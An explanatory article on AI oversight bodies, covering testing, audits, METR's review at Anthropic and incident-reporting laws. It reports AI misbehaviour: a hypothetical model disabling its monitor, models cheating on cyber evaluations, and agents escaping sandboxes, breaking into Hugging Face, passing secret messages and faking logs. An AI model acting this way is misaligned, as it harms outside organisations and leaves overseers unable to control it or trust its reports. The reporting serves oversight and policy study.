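# AI oversight units in governments and companies: what they do, what powers they have and who works in them

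## What is an AI oversight unit, and why do people want one?

An AI oversight unit is a body or team whose job is to test, monitor or restrain AI systems. Some units belong to governments, some belong to companies that build or use AI, and some are independent assessors. Most are new. The first national institutes for testing AI were set up in 2023. Much of the units' work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that trains and releases such a model is called its developer. An organisation that uses the model in its own work or products, such as a hospital or a bank, is called a deployer and may have its own oversight unit.

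People want these units because of what AI models can do. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, says that frontier models already strain cybersecurity, that biological and nuclear threats may follow, and that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

### Four forms of unit

A government testing institute studies AI models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. The best-funded example is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading systems before and after release. It cannot force developers to hand over a model or block a model's release, but developers voluntarily give it access to unreleased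 models. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

The law lets a regulator demand documents, impose penalties or require changes, and a company that refuses faces consequences. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, is one example. An older body, such as a medical-device authority, also acts as an AI regulator when the products it supervises use AI.

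A developer's safety team tests models, writes risk reports and advises on whether a model is ready for release. It has the closest view of the system, but it works for the company that profits from releasing it. A deployer's team has a narrower job. It mostly decides which AI tools staff may use and for what, and checks how those tools perform.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the private auditor's work as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They want an industry of such auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies' assessments of themselves, and partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the necessary expertise and speed. An auditor can publish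 an unfavourable finding but cannot order anyone to act on it.

### One model, from plan to daily use

Oversight units have four functions: testing and auditing, collecting incident reports, licensing, and ordering corrections. Few units perform all four. The example below uses a hypothetical model to show how the functions fit together, though some of the steps exist only as proposals.

Months before training starts, there is no model to test, so an overseer can only examine a plan. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a path on which developers at first only notify the government of a large training run, and later also submit a risk assessment. The assessment would cover the model's likely capabilities, how the company will protect the model from theft, and how it plans to test it. A developer might present this as a safety case,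 a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The nuclear power industry already uses safety cases. Licensing could also begin at this stage. A licence is permission that a company must obtain before starting an activity, and that the authority can refuse or withdraw. Belfield compares it to the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The obvious correction at this stage is an order to halt a run that the developer never declared.

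During training, the developer's safety team runs evaluations on partly trained versions of the model to test what it can do or tends to do. Employees then start using the model, often before any customer has seen it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and can have permissions that no customer would get, such as the ability to launch new training runs. Suppose that the imagined model, while repairing some code, tries to switch off a monitoring program that is slowing it down, and an engineer steps in. This is a near miss, a problem that someone caught before it did harm. Under a reporting scheme, the developer would tell the oversight unit about it, and the unit could then look for the same behaviour in other companies' models. A unit with the power to order corrections could also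 restrict the model's permissions until the developer found the cause.

In the weeks before release, several units may examine the model at once. The developer's team compares its test results with the company's safety framework, the written policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it requires before going further. A government institute might try to make the model plan a cyberattack. An auditor checks whether the company meets a stated standard, and may rely on documents and staff interviews as much as on test scores. If a licensing regime exists, a regulator then reads the results and decides whether to allow the release, a step Belfield calls a release gate. The regulator could also ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

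After release, a hospital adopts the model to summarise patient records. Testing continues because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose the model leaves a drug allergy out of a summary and a patient falls ill. This is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused or seriously risked harm. A single hospital would probably treat it as a local mistake. A unit that receives similar reports from nine hospitals can see a fault in the model and press for a repair, a ban on that use, or withdrawal, backed by the threat of losing the licence. This works only while the model runs on the developer's own servers, because nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

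### The information gap

Every step of that story requires someone outside the developer to know there is something to look at, and outsiders usually know only what the developer has told them. The company knows what it has trained, what the tests found, which results worried its staff and how its employees use the model. In the United States, developers decide whether to give outsiders access, and they grant it one release at a time under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). Brundage and colleagues write that developers can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

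Kwon and Casper contrast AI with other dangerous industries, noting that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. The public has mostly learned about AI models only at release, when users, journalists and rival companies begin to find faults. They cannot find faults this way in a model used only inside the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator needs information to know where to use its powers, but needs to use its powers to get that information. They give the example of a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 that would let officials request a developer's code, data and models, though officials would first have to know which company to ask. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company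 could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knows it exists. It proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, along with legal protection for employees who speak up.

Even a company that cooperates with outside reviewers can keep much of the evidence from the public. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave METR, a non-profit research group, extensive access to private data so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that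 METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

The exercise did produce a disagreement that outsiders would otherwise never have heard of. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but adds that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

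Access may not be enough. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence allowed several readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a general argument about this kind of difficulty. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, because an overseer who receives the missing facts can in principle understand them. It helps much less when the overseer lacks the ability to interpret a system, or when the system can behave differently under test. Regulators today mostly know enough to hold a credible conversation with developers, but lack the knowledge that comes from building such systems. According to the paper, conversational knowledge will become less adequate as models improve. If that is right, an oversight unit needs skilled staff as much as it needs legal access, and the Council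 on Foreign Relations piece notes that this expertise has been gathering in private companies.

### From 2023 to the debate of 2026

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed that the government create an agency to license AI projects once their capabilities pass a set level, with the power to revoke those licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, wanted a safety review before wide release and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Senators of both parties supported the idea, including Richard Durbin and Lindsey Graham, according to the law firm Pillsbury. AIwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that some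 experts applauded the suggestion and others disdained it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who favoured an agency, cautioned that words like "licensing" would not be enough and that the hard part was fitting enforceable rules to the risks, The Decoder reported.

Congress created no such agency, and governments set up testing institutes instead. The UK and the United States both announced theirs in November 2023, and by September 2024 Belfield described an international network of them. Binding rules came later. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, California passed a law on frontier models that September, and New York followed in December. Before California passed its law, its governor had vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave that advice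 under the motto "trust but verify", recommending transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events.

The argument returned to Washington in 2026 because of fears about cyberattacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that these fears had twice that summer pushed a reluctant administration into improvised regulation, first over models from Anthropic and then over one from OpenAI. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies use a classified test to decide which models count as "covered", then ask developers to hand those models over for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised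 its testing framework in August and did not publish it.

By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release. Hassabis gave the most detailed plan, proposing a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days. Review would be voluntary at first, but models would later need the body's approval to be sold in the United States. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies instead intend to launch their own body by early 2027 without government oversight, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In October Baird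 (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, judged Congress unprepared to legislate and called for a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The case against a dedicated unit

Many people doubt that AI needs overseers of its own. AI is a general technology, like electricity or software, and most of the harm it does falls under existing laws. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a model made the choice. Medical regulators are responsible for faulty diagnostic tools, and consumer protection officials for chatbots that cheat customers. These officials know what good practice looks like in their fields. A central AI unit would understand the models better but would know less about hospitals and banks, and companies would answer to two authorities for the same act.

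IBM's Christina Montgomery made a version of this argument to senators at the 2023 hearing, asking them to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Bommasani and colleagues give this position some support. They think existing regulators could deal with many of the problems that incident reports reveal, perhaps without new AI-specific authority, but they also expect a review of existing powers to find gaps.

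The objection is strongest for deployers, whose mistakes happen in a hospital or bank that already has a supervisor. It is weaker for developers. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to habits inherited from product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it, that the risk comes from customers' use, and that duties start when the product goes on sale. A model used only by its developer's employees never goes on sale, so those duties never start. Banking supervisors and medical-device authorities also have little reason to check, before release, whether a general-purpose model can help someone break into a power grid.

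## How does a unit test and audit an AI system?

Most serious examinations of an AI system combine evaluations of the model with an audit of the company behind it, and all of them begin with getting access.

### Access limits what an examiner can conclude

Before testing starts, the examiner and the developer agree on what the examiner may see, for how long, and who controls what gets published. The EU's AI Office can compel access, but elsewhere the two sides usually negotiate these terms.

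An examiner with only the public interface uses the model as any customer would. The examiner can prove that a fault exists by triggering it. But when the model refuses a dangerous request, the examiner can't tell whether the model is unable to comply or a safeguard stopped it.

A unit can test a model with its safeguards off to find out what the model itself can do. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a simulated computer network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result shows the government what a thief who stole the model could do with it, but shows little about what an ordinary customer could do. To judge the safeguards, an examiner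 has to repeat the tests with them switched on.

Checking claims about a company, rather than its model, requires internal data such as training records, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. An examiner can use these to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework and whether it published the bad results along with the good ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information is rarely enough to tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Even an examiner with deep access mostly sees what the company provides.

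### Choosing the risks and running the tests

No examiner can test for everything. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. UK AISI has a narrower list. By the end of 2025, it had tested more than 30 leading models, with sets of tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

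The examiner then turns each risk into tasks with a clear outcome, such as "obtain this file from that server". The usual score is a pass rate, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in a fixed number of attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with the same pass rate can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, and that a software bug in the test can spoil the result. Examiners therefore also read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. Reading them has become more important because in July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

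A low score can also mislead if the examiner stopped the test too early. Models work through a task by producing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and most tests cap the number. UK AISI showed how much scores depend on this computing budget in a briefing covered on 3 July by MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the cap step by step and compared the scores. About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some required 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the cap reached at least 30 million.

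The researchers also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of extra computing. A government relying on the lower-budget tests would have underestimated both the danger and how fast it was growing. The gains were largest on tasks where a model can check its own work, such as by running code. On a set of healthcare questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

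Larger token budgets make tests more expensive and slower. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster release cycles leave fewer days to run them. To address this, the institute has a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

Testing can be dangerous. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its tests before resuming most of them around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

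### What 3,000 clean trials prove

An examiner who gives a model 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures can conclude that its failure rate on such trials is probably low, but not that the model is safe.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing all 3,000 is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The examiner looks for the highest *p* that would still produce a clean sheet 5% of the time:

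(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.001

If an examiner runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures, the system's failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials when none of them failed. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the examiner would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to roughly 1.6 in 1,000.

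The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 questions provides much less information than testing 3,000 different questions. The trials also don't resemble real use if the model behaves better when it detects a test, or if an attacker keeps trying until something works. For rare but catastrophic failures, an examiner therefore needs other evidence, including how the developer trained the model and what monitoring would catch a failure in use.

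### Documents and interviews: METR at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an unusually detailed study, based on internal data, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Such a speed-up matters because capabilities could grow faster than safeguards if models help to build better models.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw training metrics, computing use in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They also had staffing data and employee surveys. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up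 the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the published support comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

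It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Models could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own.

This is a good way to state uncertainty, because readers can see which choices change the number. But the published evidence is weaker than the evidence that persuaded METR. Anthropic's redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, so readers can at least see what is missing.

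Anthropic also narrowed the scope midway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

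METR's criticism of the company's August risk report shows what internal access can add. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The factor of two mattered because METR's review depended on whether the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider could not have discovered the difference in tone between the two versions by testing the model.

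### Reporting the findings and checking the repairs

Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should state its scope, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and level of confidence. They would let companies publish a redacted version as long as the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report. They also want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, for example after the developer changes the model.

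Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that examiners should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the examiner was any good. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would notice. On the other side, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable, but when the company alone decides what is sensitive, readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company.

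Test findings are useful only if someone acts on them. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, Beaumont writes, and the institute works with developers on fixes. The examiner should then retest with both old and new cases, because a developer can fix the exact example in a report without fixing the underlying fault.

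Fixes for the problems an audit finds often go unverified. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected live systems, but that METR had not verified this.

Auditors also need to recheck written arguments. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the company's survey of how staff used its models. It then published a second assessment, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which marks where non-public evidence influenced its judgement.

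### Private auditors and levels of assurance

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a one-off contract between a non-profit and a willing company. Brundage and colleagues want to turn such arrangements into a profession. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much an audit took on trust:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavier reliance on the company's information, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
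| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, and a look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and more claims checked directly | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The scale would stop a company from presenting a brief test of one product as proof that the whole organisation is safe. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the accounting firms of listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the profession they recommend. There is also a dispute over who should pay the auditors.

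Another proposal would give private assessors a more official role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggested that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to hire one. Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a voluntary version in which a government would license "independent verification organisations", and developers that passed their checks would gain some protection in lawsuits. Specialists could update technical requirements faster than a legislature could. But verifiers might compete for clients by being lenient, so this approach depends on a government that can spot lax verifiers and revoke their licences.

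Cotra doubts that the field is ready for any of this. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would have outside investigators produce new evidence first, as scientists do, with standards to follow. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, saying that auditing needs meaningful standards. The objection is weaker for plain factual claims. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised or reported its computing use correctly, but a certificate saying that a model will never escape human control would be worth very little today.

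### New York's audit law

New York City already requires audits of a simpler kind of AI, software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses such software must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may keep using a tool with a low one.

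In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't distinguish a violation from an exemption, and the paper's title refers to this ambiguity. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results chose not to publish.

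Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the same law for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, which had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so few can complain.

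An audit requirement for frontier models would avoid some of the problems with New York's law, because there are few developers and the main ones are well known. It could still repeat the worst mistake if developers decided which models the law covered, particularly models they use only internally. Legislators would also have to include two things New York left out: a definition of what counts as failing and a guarantee that the auditor can get the data.

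### Inspectors who stay

An annual audit would miss a great deal because AI companies change their products every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews of slow-changing things such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

Nuclear regulators go further. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules entitle them to immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and forbid plant staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks. Residents see the plant on ordinary days as well as on days when staff have prepared for visitors. The commission rotates residents to keep them from growing too close to the people they watch, and it can order a plant to shut down based on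 what they find.

American banking law requires an on-site examination of most banks at least every 12 months, with a longer interval for small, sound ones, and regulators have long assigned permanent teams to the largest. Examiners can demand internal records and order corrections, but they keep most of their findings confidential. The public learns less from these examinations than it does from METR, but banks can't decline to take part.

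In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, citing banking as a precedent. METR's team began to receive this access in October. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

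The November assessment supports parts of both positions. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important question, which an evaluator under the company's control would have avoided. But Anthropic also cancelled one line of inquiry and removed most of the best evidence, which a bank could not do to a federal examiner.

Legal power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had been too slow to recognise how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix the ones they found.

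## How does AI incident reporting work?

Incident reporting collects faults that testing missed because examiners didn't think to look for them. A company or a user notices that a model has done something dangerous and tells an oversight unit, which judges how serious it is and may warn others or investigate. Whoever designs the scheme must decide what counts as an incident, who must report it and how fast, who receives the report, what the public sees, and whether the law protects people who report.

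Few governments had made these decisions before 2025. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its law two months later, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

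### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had got into other organisations' computer systems.

The most serious case began as an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to steal the test answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack. According to METR, the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's public log of such events, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company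 used only internally.

In late May, OpenAI noticed models escaping their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a test, and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) likewise reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

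Other cases followed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta disclosed an intrusion of its own, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government's new AI task force took up its first case in October, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

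### Three laws compared

The table sets out the reporting duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The American columns are based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act in 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, which contains more detailed commitments that developers can sign to show they comply.

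| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
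| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay". The Code allows 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
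| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.

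The European definition is vaguer and covers much smaller harms, since one death is enough. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or loosely described, and that industry has complained about the confusion. A company's lawyers have to decide what makes harm to property "serious" before the reporting deadline.

When a reporting deadline begins matters as much as its length. In California, the period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which gives companies some reason not to investigate closely. In New York, it starts either at discovery or when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by putting off a final conclusion. Short deadlines produce incomplete reports, so both states let companies amend them. The EU Code goes further and calls for updates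 at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the problem, then a final report within 60 days.

The American penalties are small and apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over that threshold, and a negligible share for the largest developers.

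Neither state requires deployers to report anything. The hospital in the earlier example could use the public reporting form, but one missed drug allergy would rarely fit the definition, and the pattern across nine hospitals could easily go unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face attack under each law

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The reporting categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody had reported one. The damage was also far too small to count as a catastrophe.

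The deception category is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, and faking activity logs looks very much like that. The law exempts behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable people could disagree about whether it did. Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. His office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

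If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days after discovering it to report it. The escapes in late May would not have counted, because they had not yet harmed anyone. If the law had covered them with the same deadline, the state would have received a report by about mid-June, before the Hugging Face break-in in July.

New York's law would have led to the same result even if it had already been in force, because it copied California's definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the March amendment brought key definitions into line with California's. A qualifying incident would have had to be reported within 72 hours. The New York State Senate's earlier text would probably have covered the attack. It defined a safety incident as one that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody was hurt.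 Its examples included a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls.

OpenAI did file a report in Europe. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and some lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers internal tests. If they are right, Europe's reporting duty is weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

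Filing voluntarily avoids that argument and has little downside. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes in its guide to the Commission's reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about its other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported in September that the company had not sent the AI Office a formal report about the German website, which its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. It had also not reported a May episode involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI says it could not confirm the attempts and that the agents performed harmless tasks and fetched public information.

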